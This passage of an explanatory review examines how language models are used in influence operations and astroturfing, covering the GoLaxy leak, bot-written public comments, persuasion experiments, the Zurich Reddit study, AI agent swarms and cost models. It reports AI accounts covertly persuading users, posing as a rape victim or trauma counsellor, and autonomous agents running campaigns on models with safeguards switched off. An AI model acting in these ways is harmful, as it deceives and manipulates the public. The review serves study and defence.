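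The evidence from India is stronger than the evidence from Taiwan. Indian creators described their own work, while Taiwanese defenders had to infer from the outside that a model was involved, and fluent text is weak evidence of that. The researchers found participants partly through other participants, so the interviews show that these uses exist but not how common they are. The interviews also took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when models were far weaker than today's, so complaints about broken English in translations, for instance, are probably out of date. None of the interviews measured how many people a campaign reached.

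### GoLaxy's plans and claims

Daepp and colleagues also describe "precision propaganda", which tailors a message to a narrow audience. In India this meant adjusting videos to viewers' caste and occupation. The most extreme version is a message based on a model of one person's opinions. For this they cite an account by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, who in 2025 made public a leak from the Chinese company GoLaxy.

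The nearly 400 pages of leaked documents describe a system that collects social media posts, profiles the people who wrote them, and generates messages for realistic personas to send to those people. The company had compiled data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. According to the documents, the company had already worked on operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

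GoLaxy denied this, telling *The New York Times* that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling system and that its products relied mainly on public data. The newspaper also reported that American officials had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign inside the United States.

The GoLaxy documents mostly describe a product and its intended uses, whereas the leaked files that provided some of the best evidence about the Chinese district of Zhanggong contained the posts themselves. A company that hopes to win government contracts may exaggerate what its software can do, just as Klink had reason to exaggerate what CiviClick had done for him. A file on a member of Congress doesn't show that anybody sent that person a tailored message, and such a file is easy to compile from public sources. Checking whether the system worked as described would require the personas' posts and the platforms'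 records of who saw them.

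## How convincing is machine-written text in experiments?

Researchers running an experiment know which texts a machine wrote and who read them. Nobody outside GoLaxy can check this for GoLaxy's personas. Experiments can therefore test whether readers recognise machine-written text and whether it changes their opinions. These are separate questions, because readers may mistake a machine's dull comment for a person's and ignore it, or know they are talking to a chatbot and change their minds anyway.

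### 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Max Weiss, a Harvard student, ran the Medicaid test that Schneier and Farrell later described. In October 2019 Idaho was seeking federal approval for Medicaid work requirements, and the public could comment through a government website. Weiss had learned how much advocacy groups value these consultations and realised how easily bots could flood them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

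*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss submitted machine-written comments to a federal consultation on an Idaho plan. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model generated 179,034 comments, and Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001. A program filed these over four days. The site blocked Weiss's computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The fakes made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation.

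On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency about the test, gave it a list of the fakes and withdrew them all. Each fake carried a three-character tag so that officials could check the list.

Weiss then asked 108 online workers, who had first passed a test on obvious examples, to sort a sample of the fakes from other people's comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the fakes and 67% of the other comments to be human. Some real commenters looked like bots because they had left "[Insert Comment Here]" in a form letter.

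The workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official might read more carefully. Weiss had also chosen the best drafts, so the test shows what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. Reading 2,082 drafts at the workers' pace would take nearly eight hours, though drafts from today's models need much less checking.

Weiss did not include a mail-merge template for comparison. The templated net neutrality letters also looked normal when people read them one at a time, so the workers might have done just as badly with those. The test shows that GPT-2's text could pass as human-written, but not that it was more convincing than templates.

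GPT-2 also invented relevant experience. One fake comment claimed that its author had been a social worker in Idaho for over 35 years. An agency that believed it would be misled by the kind of false evidence Mendelson warned about in the example of the invented wheelchair user.

### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) tested politicians' offices instead of paid survey-takers. In 2020 they had students write left- and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and gave the letters to GPT-3 as examples. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators.

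The legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. On three of the six issues, the response rates did not differ, Kreps and Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

The overall gap is small but probably not due to chance. If half the emails came from each source and every reply was independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, less than half the gap. Some offices may have noticed something odd about GPT-3's letters or found them less worth answering. Either way, an operator could have made up for the lost replies by sending 12% more letters.

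A reply is only indirect evidence that a letter fooled anyone. An office that acknowledges all its mail would answer even a letter it suspected was fake. Silence is also weak evidence that an office detected a fake, because offices ignored five out of six human-written letters. The experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed position.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims. More than 8,000 Americans took part. Among those who had not read an article about a claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version.

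GPT-3 therefore achieved most of the original's effect:

(43.5 − 24.4) / (47.4 − 24.4) = 83%

GPT-3's articles were slightly less convincing than the propagandists' own, but could match them when a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles. GPT-3's main advantage was therefore that it could save propagandists work. Without the real propaganda for comparison, the 19-point rise from GPT-3's articles might have looked like a new danger.

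### AI against champion debaters

More recent models can persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which paid participants chatted with a person or an AI without being told which. In the experiments on political opinions, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance.

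Randomly chosen members of the public shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

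The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. That made it only as persuasive as the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI and shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

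An astroturfer who posts short comments would lose this advantage in volume. But most paid commenters are not champion debaters, and even the restricted AI was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public. A troll farm could therefore gain something from a model even with short messages, if people talked with its accounts.

Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

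### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They paid 3,160 American voters to use an assistant they had built, similar to ChatGPT. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

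| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site.

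Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert instruction increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

which is more than five times the actual figure. The covert arguments were also weaker. In a typical conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. In addition, the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier.

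Although the arguments were brief, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully might change more minds, but would also be easier to catch.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies from 34 accounts.

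The unpublished draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the software. One used only the text of the post. Another also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. In every version, the software wrote 16 replies and another model chose the best.

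| Source of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personal details made no detectable difference, so there is reason to doubt that profiles like GoLaxy's would make messages much more persuasive. Such profiles may still help an operator choose whom to contact.

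The gap between AI and people is harder to interpret. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because users later deleted them. The Decoder reports totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, although the researchers calculated that rate differently. A delta also shows only that a reply impressed somebody who had asked for counterarguments. It doesn't show whether the person's opinion had changed a month later.

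The AI accounts could also lie about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 43%, the AI claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. Its personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Human sock puppets can also gain authority from invented identities, which honest commenters can't use. The experiment compared AI sock puppets with ordinary users, so it can't separate the effect of the writing from that of the lies. A comparison with people who were also free to invent identities would have given a better estimate of uplift.

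According to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. However, Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, although it is unclear exactly when.

### The dispute over the Reddit study

The users had not agreed to take part, and the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They also said they had checked every comment for harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators replied that researchers had often worked with the forum openly, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the discussions without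 experimenting on users.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that when the researchers instructed the model to guess users' characteristics, they falsely told it that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

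The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Weiss had also deceived the public but could withdraw the comments before officials used them, whereas the Zurich researchers could not undo the conversations. Someone may have confided in an account that claimed to have been through a similar trauma, or changed their mind because of an experience that never happened. The decision not to publish also makes the results harder to check. The released comments do not show which of the three versions produced each one, so outsiders cannot use them to reproduce the comparison.

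### One speaker or an apparent crowd?

Most of these experiments differ from astroturfing in ways that affect how persuasive a text can be.

| Setting | Why people read it | Typical length | Who seems to be speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with an AI | They took part for money | Six replies of about 294 words | One unknown partner |
| Covert chatbot | They were asking about something else | 54 words on the subject | A familiar assistant |
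| Reddit experiment | They had asked for counterarguments | 226 words | One forum member |
| Astroturfed comments | They came across them | Often a sentence or two | Many independent people |

A reader scrolling past a comment spends a few seconds on it and asks no questions, so there is no room for the long exchange of facts that made AI so effective against the debaters. The covert chatbot, which had little effect, is a closer comparison. But an astroturfer also tries to make an opinion look popular, which a single speaker cannot do. The earlier experiment with fake upvotes suggests that apparent approval can influence people even without an argument.

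In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) tested repeated messages, which more closely resemble a crowd. They had ChatGPT reword messages that two American disinformation campaigns had repeated. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, the reworded messages made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story, while identical copies had no detectable effect on this perception. This supports the Indian operators' decision to vary their captions, but the two sets of messages differed little on most other measures. A mail-merge template might also have produced enough variety, but the researchers did not test one.

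Other experiments put a single AI into a group of people. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a bot shifted participants' beliefs towards the truth, and some chose to follow it even though they partly suspected it was a bot. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that joined groups of four or five people and supplied arguments they had missed, which broadened the discussion even when the bot was labelled as AI. Both bots were meant to help, and neither posed as several people who agreed with each other.

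Researchers can create a large crowd cheaply by using language models to simulate the audience as well as write the text. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) does this and presents its findings as propositions to test, not established facts about people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people became slightly more moderate on average after reading three comments from their peers. Language models given each person's profile and starting opinion reproduced these changes poorly. A simulation could therefore greatly overstate or understate how much a fake crowd would influence real readers.

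## Which parts of an operation does a language model make cheaper or harder to catch?

Experiments can measure how well a model writes, but an operator gains little from good writing if something else was limiting the operation. Researchers disagree about what limited these operations. Some cite the cost and quality of text, some the public's limited attention, and others the limits of human staff.

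### A forecast from 2023 and its critics

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted in January 2023 that language models would bring in new propagandists, favour firms for hire, and make campaigns larger, more personal and harder to discover. Its best argument is that a model that writes a new article in seconds removes the need for two risky shortcuts, plagiarising articles and hiring freelancers. Russian military intelligence ran a website, Inside Syria Media Center, under the names of invented journalists. The operators began copying text from one persona's articles into another's, and an editor who had received one of the articles started asking questions. Another Russian operation then hired real freelancers, some of whom looked into their employer and exposed it.

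The forecast would look wrong if operators with easy access to models rarely used them, or if copied text kept exposing their operations. The evidence so far mostly supports the forecast. Indian operators used ChatGPT to vary their captions, and a Philippine marketing company used it to write political comments in bulk. Renée DiResta, who worked on the forecast, finds in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

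In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued against such forecasts on the grounds that supply had never limited the reach of false stories. These stories were already free and plentiful, yet most people saw very few of them, and a small group of committed readers saw most. Adding more posts would not give people more time to read. Misleading content is also so rare compared with reliable news that, to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

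*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2024 elections, adds evidence that even heavy exposure may do little. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

This reply works better for false news than for astroturfing, because some astroturfing appears where people will read it anyway. Amazon shoppers read reviews before they buy, and a government agency has to process the comments it receives. Simon and colleagues also relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and set aside chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which were speculative in 2023. A campaign that used a model to win a large audience after posts written by people had failed would be good evidence against their argument.

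### Would a swarm be different?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could remove the limits of human staff. *Science* published their article in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
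- adapt in real time to engagement and to people's replies
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, an interview with Daniel Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, lists among its topics why earlier influence operations are an unreliable baseline for today's risk. An article they co-wrote uses the Internet Research Agency's weak results on Twitter in 2016 to illustrate how slowly and expensively people work. An AI swarm could test huge numbers of messages, find communities that the Russians missed, and make one opinion look popular in many unrelated groups at once.

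But speed alone would not have solved the Russians' problem. If the same few partisans had kept following the accounts, more posts would mostly have reached people who already agreed. A swarm would have to reach different people. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the harms are conditional, and note that some users are moving to smaller communities and verified news outlets, which could limit the harms.

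*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates swarms from botnets and from synthetic personas that people direct. A swarm's agents must adapt to feedback and have some autonomy, so a large network of fluent accounts would not prove that a swarm exists. The best evidence would be an operator's logs of agents changing tactics without instructions.

The closest public case so far comes from September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, in *The New York Times*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents with minimal human involvement. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. The campaigns were crude. The report, which relies on security researchers and unnamed American officials,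 is decent evidence that agents can now run every stage of a campaign. But if the agents never learned from how readers responded, they would be closer to a well-equipped botnet than to a swarm.

If such campaigns still reach few people after cheap agents have been available for several years, the case for treating swarms as a new kind of threat will be much weaker.

### Real people, machine-written posts

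Another approach leaves the posting to real people. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call it "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software turns it into thousands of different posts, each matched to one participant's background and writing style, and the participants publish them on their own accounts. One such platform, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

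The method's main advantage is that it uses real people's accounts, with genuine histories and friends, so a platform has no fake accounts to remove. The organizers mislead readers about who directs the campaign, as the drug companies did when they recruited letter writers in 1993.

Recruitment is the hard part. Kunst and colleagues describe campaigns that encourage users to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours so that organisers can find more recruits. They also cite RentAHuman.ai, a site where AI systems direct and pay people to do tasks. Payment does not guarantee enough recruits, as the crowdturfing test on Weibo showed.

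Kunst and colleagues also note that coordinated posting could help people who struggle to express their opinions, and could let scattered activists compete with lobbyists. But they answer that the commercial platforms hide who gives the instructions and favour whoever has the most money. Their concern is that the campaigns remove the obstacles that used to make coordination detectable; they do not claim that the campaigns change minds. That concern would be much weaker if platform records showed that participants rewrote or rejected most of their drafts, or that the apps recruited no more people than an ordinary petition.

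### Free text in the net neutrality fraud

The cost formula shows how much the answer depends on the type of operation. The $1,000 assumed earlier for the broadband industry's template comes to $0.0008 for each of 1.3 million letters. Free text would therefore have changed the price of a fake comment from

$0.4900 to $0.4892

which is a saving of 0.2%. A $10,000 template would raise the saving to 1.6%. If the forgers' own costs were only 5 cents per comment and the rest was profit, the saving would still be just 15%, even with the expensive template.

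Writing the letters with a language model might have cost more than using the $1,000 template. At the prices Musser quotes for 2023, a 200-word letter would have cost roughly 0.4 to 1.6 cents, or 5 to 20 times as much per letter as the template.

Any large benefit must therefore come from hiding the repetition. The FCC left the fakes in its docket, so disguising them better could not have kept more of them there, though it could at a stricter agency. The table is based on the assumptions that other costs stay the same and that 80% of machine-written letters remain in the docket.

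| Templated letters that survive | Cost per survivor with templates | With a model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.61 | $0.61 | Almost none |
| 50% | $0.98 | $0.61 | 38% |
| 20% | $2.45 | $0.61 | 75% |

The 80% figure is probably too high. Kao's method grouped comments by meaning, so a million reworded letters making the same three points might still have ended up in one cluster. To avoid that, the operator would have had to vary the arguments as well as the words. Even then, the email addresses would have matched a single data breach.

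### The same tool in a troll farm

A troll farm pays people to write, so a model can save it much more. If staff review a model's drafts instead of writing posts themselves, the text cost becomes

(cost of a handwritten post / speed-up from reviewing + model's fee) / share of drafts that are usable

Musser puts a handwritten post at 44 cents on average and assumes that people review drafts 2 to 10 times as fast as they write. With a fivefold speed-up, a fee of one cent and 75% usable drafts, the text costs

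($0.44 / 5 + $0.01) / 0.75 = $0.13

Suppose also that accounts and delivery cost 10 cents per post and that 80% of posts survive. The cost per surviving post then falls from $0.68 to $0.29. Every input except the 44 cents is an assumption, so the table shows results for other values.

| Assumptions | By hand | With a model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.68 | $0.29 | −57% |
| Twofold speed-up, half of drafts usable | $0.68 | $0.70 | +4% |
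| Tenfold speed-up, all drafts usable | $0.68 | $0.19 | −71% |
| Nobody reviews the drafts | $0.68 | $0.14 | −80% |
| Nobody reviews them, and only 40% survive | $0.68 | $0.28 | −59% |
| Accounts and delivery cost $1 per post | $1.80 | $1.41 | −21% |

The second row describes a weak model, and today's models are far better. The fifth row shows that removing the reviewers saves almost nothing if careless posts halve the survival rate, so an operator might still pay for them.

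Musser's own simulations give similar results for writing alone. On average, a model starts to save money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. When 75% are usable, it cuts the cost of writing by more than 67%, saving over $3 million in a campaign of 10 million tweets.

Saving a given percentage on writing cuts an operation's whole budget by a smaller percentage. The Internet Research Agency reportedly had about $10 million in 2014, half of it for cash payments that were probably wages. If all of those payments had gone to writers, a 70% saving on writing would have cut the budget by 35%.

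Some influence operations still require substantial resources, even though language models have made text cheaper to produce. OpenAI described a Chinese law enforcement campaign as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Officials may have needed the resources for tasks other than writing, or they may have had little reason to economise.

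### Personas, accounts and delivery

A model can invent a persona in seconds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. But a forger who needs real residents' names still has to copy them from somewhere, and an honest campaign still has to ask those residents for consent.

The agents *The New York Times* described also opened the accounts. This saves the most where people used to do it by hand. If a worker on $4 an hour takes five minutes to set up an account, the labour costs 33 cents, and a phone verification might add 10 cents. An agent removes most of the labour cost but not the verification cost. Agents offer bulk sellers little, because those sellers had already automated registration by 2013, when they charged 4 cents for a Twitter account. Agents help more with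 maintaining accounts, because a believable persona needs regular attention for months.

Anyone who could program could already automate delivery easily. The operators in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, so a model may help most when an operator can't program. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different tasks.

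Companies can ban operators from their models, but this does little to stop them if a good alternative is free to download. Musser estimates that if the free model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million tweets, or 2.5 cents per tweet. The recent Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns fit this prediction, since they used downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off by the operators. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) shows that small models on ordinary hardware can produce political posts in a consistent persona with no human involvement.

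### Do agents leave traces?

Rewording defeats a search for identical text, but agents that work together still have to do some of the same things. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents. They told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, without telling them how to cooperate. The ten did not know who their teammates were in one version, knew in a second, and in a third also discussed strategy and voted on it.

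Knowing their teammates made the agents coordinate almost as closely as voting did. It also made them easier to find, because their posts became more alike in meaning and they shared more of the same messages. Orlando and colleagues measured this overlap with weighted cosine similarity, the same calculation that linked accounts A and B in the earlier example.

In USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), the researchers advise platforms to look for such patterns even when each post seems natural. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that the study was only a simulation. The agents also had no instructions to hide. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine movements, with varied wording and irregular posting times.

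Agents that never share each other's posts are harder to link, but they lose much of the amplification that makes a network useful. Similarly, Olejnik points out that the consistency that makes stable personas convincing also gives detectors a pattern to look for, and that the personas became more extreme when they had to answer counterarguments.

Cyborg propaganda is harder to detect because the accounts are real and the wording differs. If an app notifies 5,000 people at once, their posts may still arrive together, but posts from genuine supporters who have just seen the same news also arrive together.

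### When readers ask a chatbot

An operator with a model still has to find an audience, though readers' own use of AI may now help. On 20 October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, so the sceptics' main objection has less force here. The effect depends on how many people asked and believed the answer.

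Operators can target AI training data without using a language model. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training AI systems. If so, the network benefits from AI even when it only copies articles.

A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents a Clemson University study that followed false stories about President Zelensky from social media into Google searches. The Clemson researchers think Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Surveys of political attitudes, which provide much of the sceptics' evidence, would not measure that effect. But to attribute it to a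 language model, researchers would have to compare the searches that followed machine-written stories with those that followed similar stories written by people.
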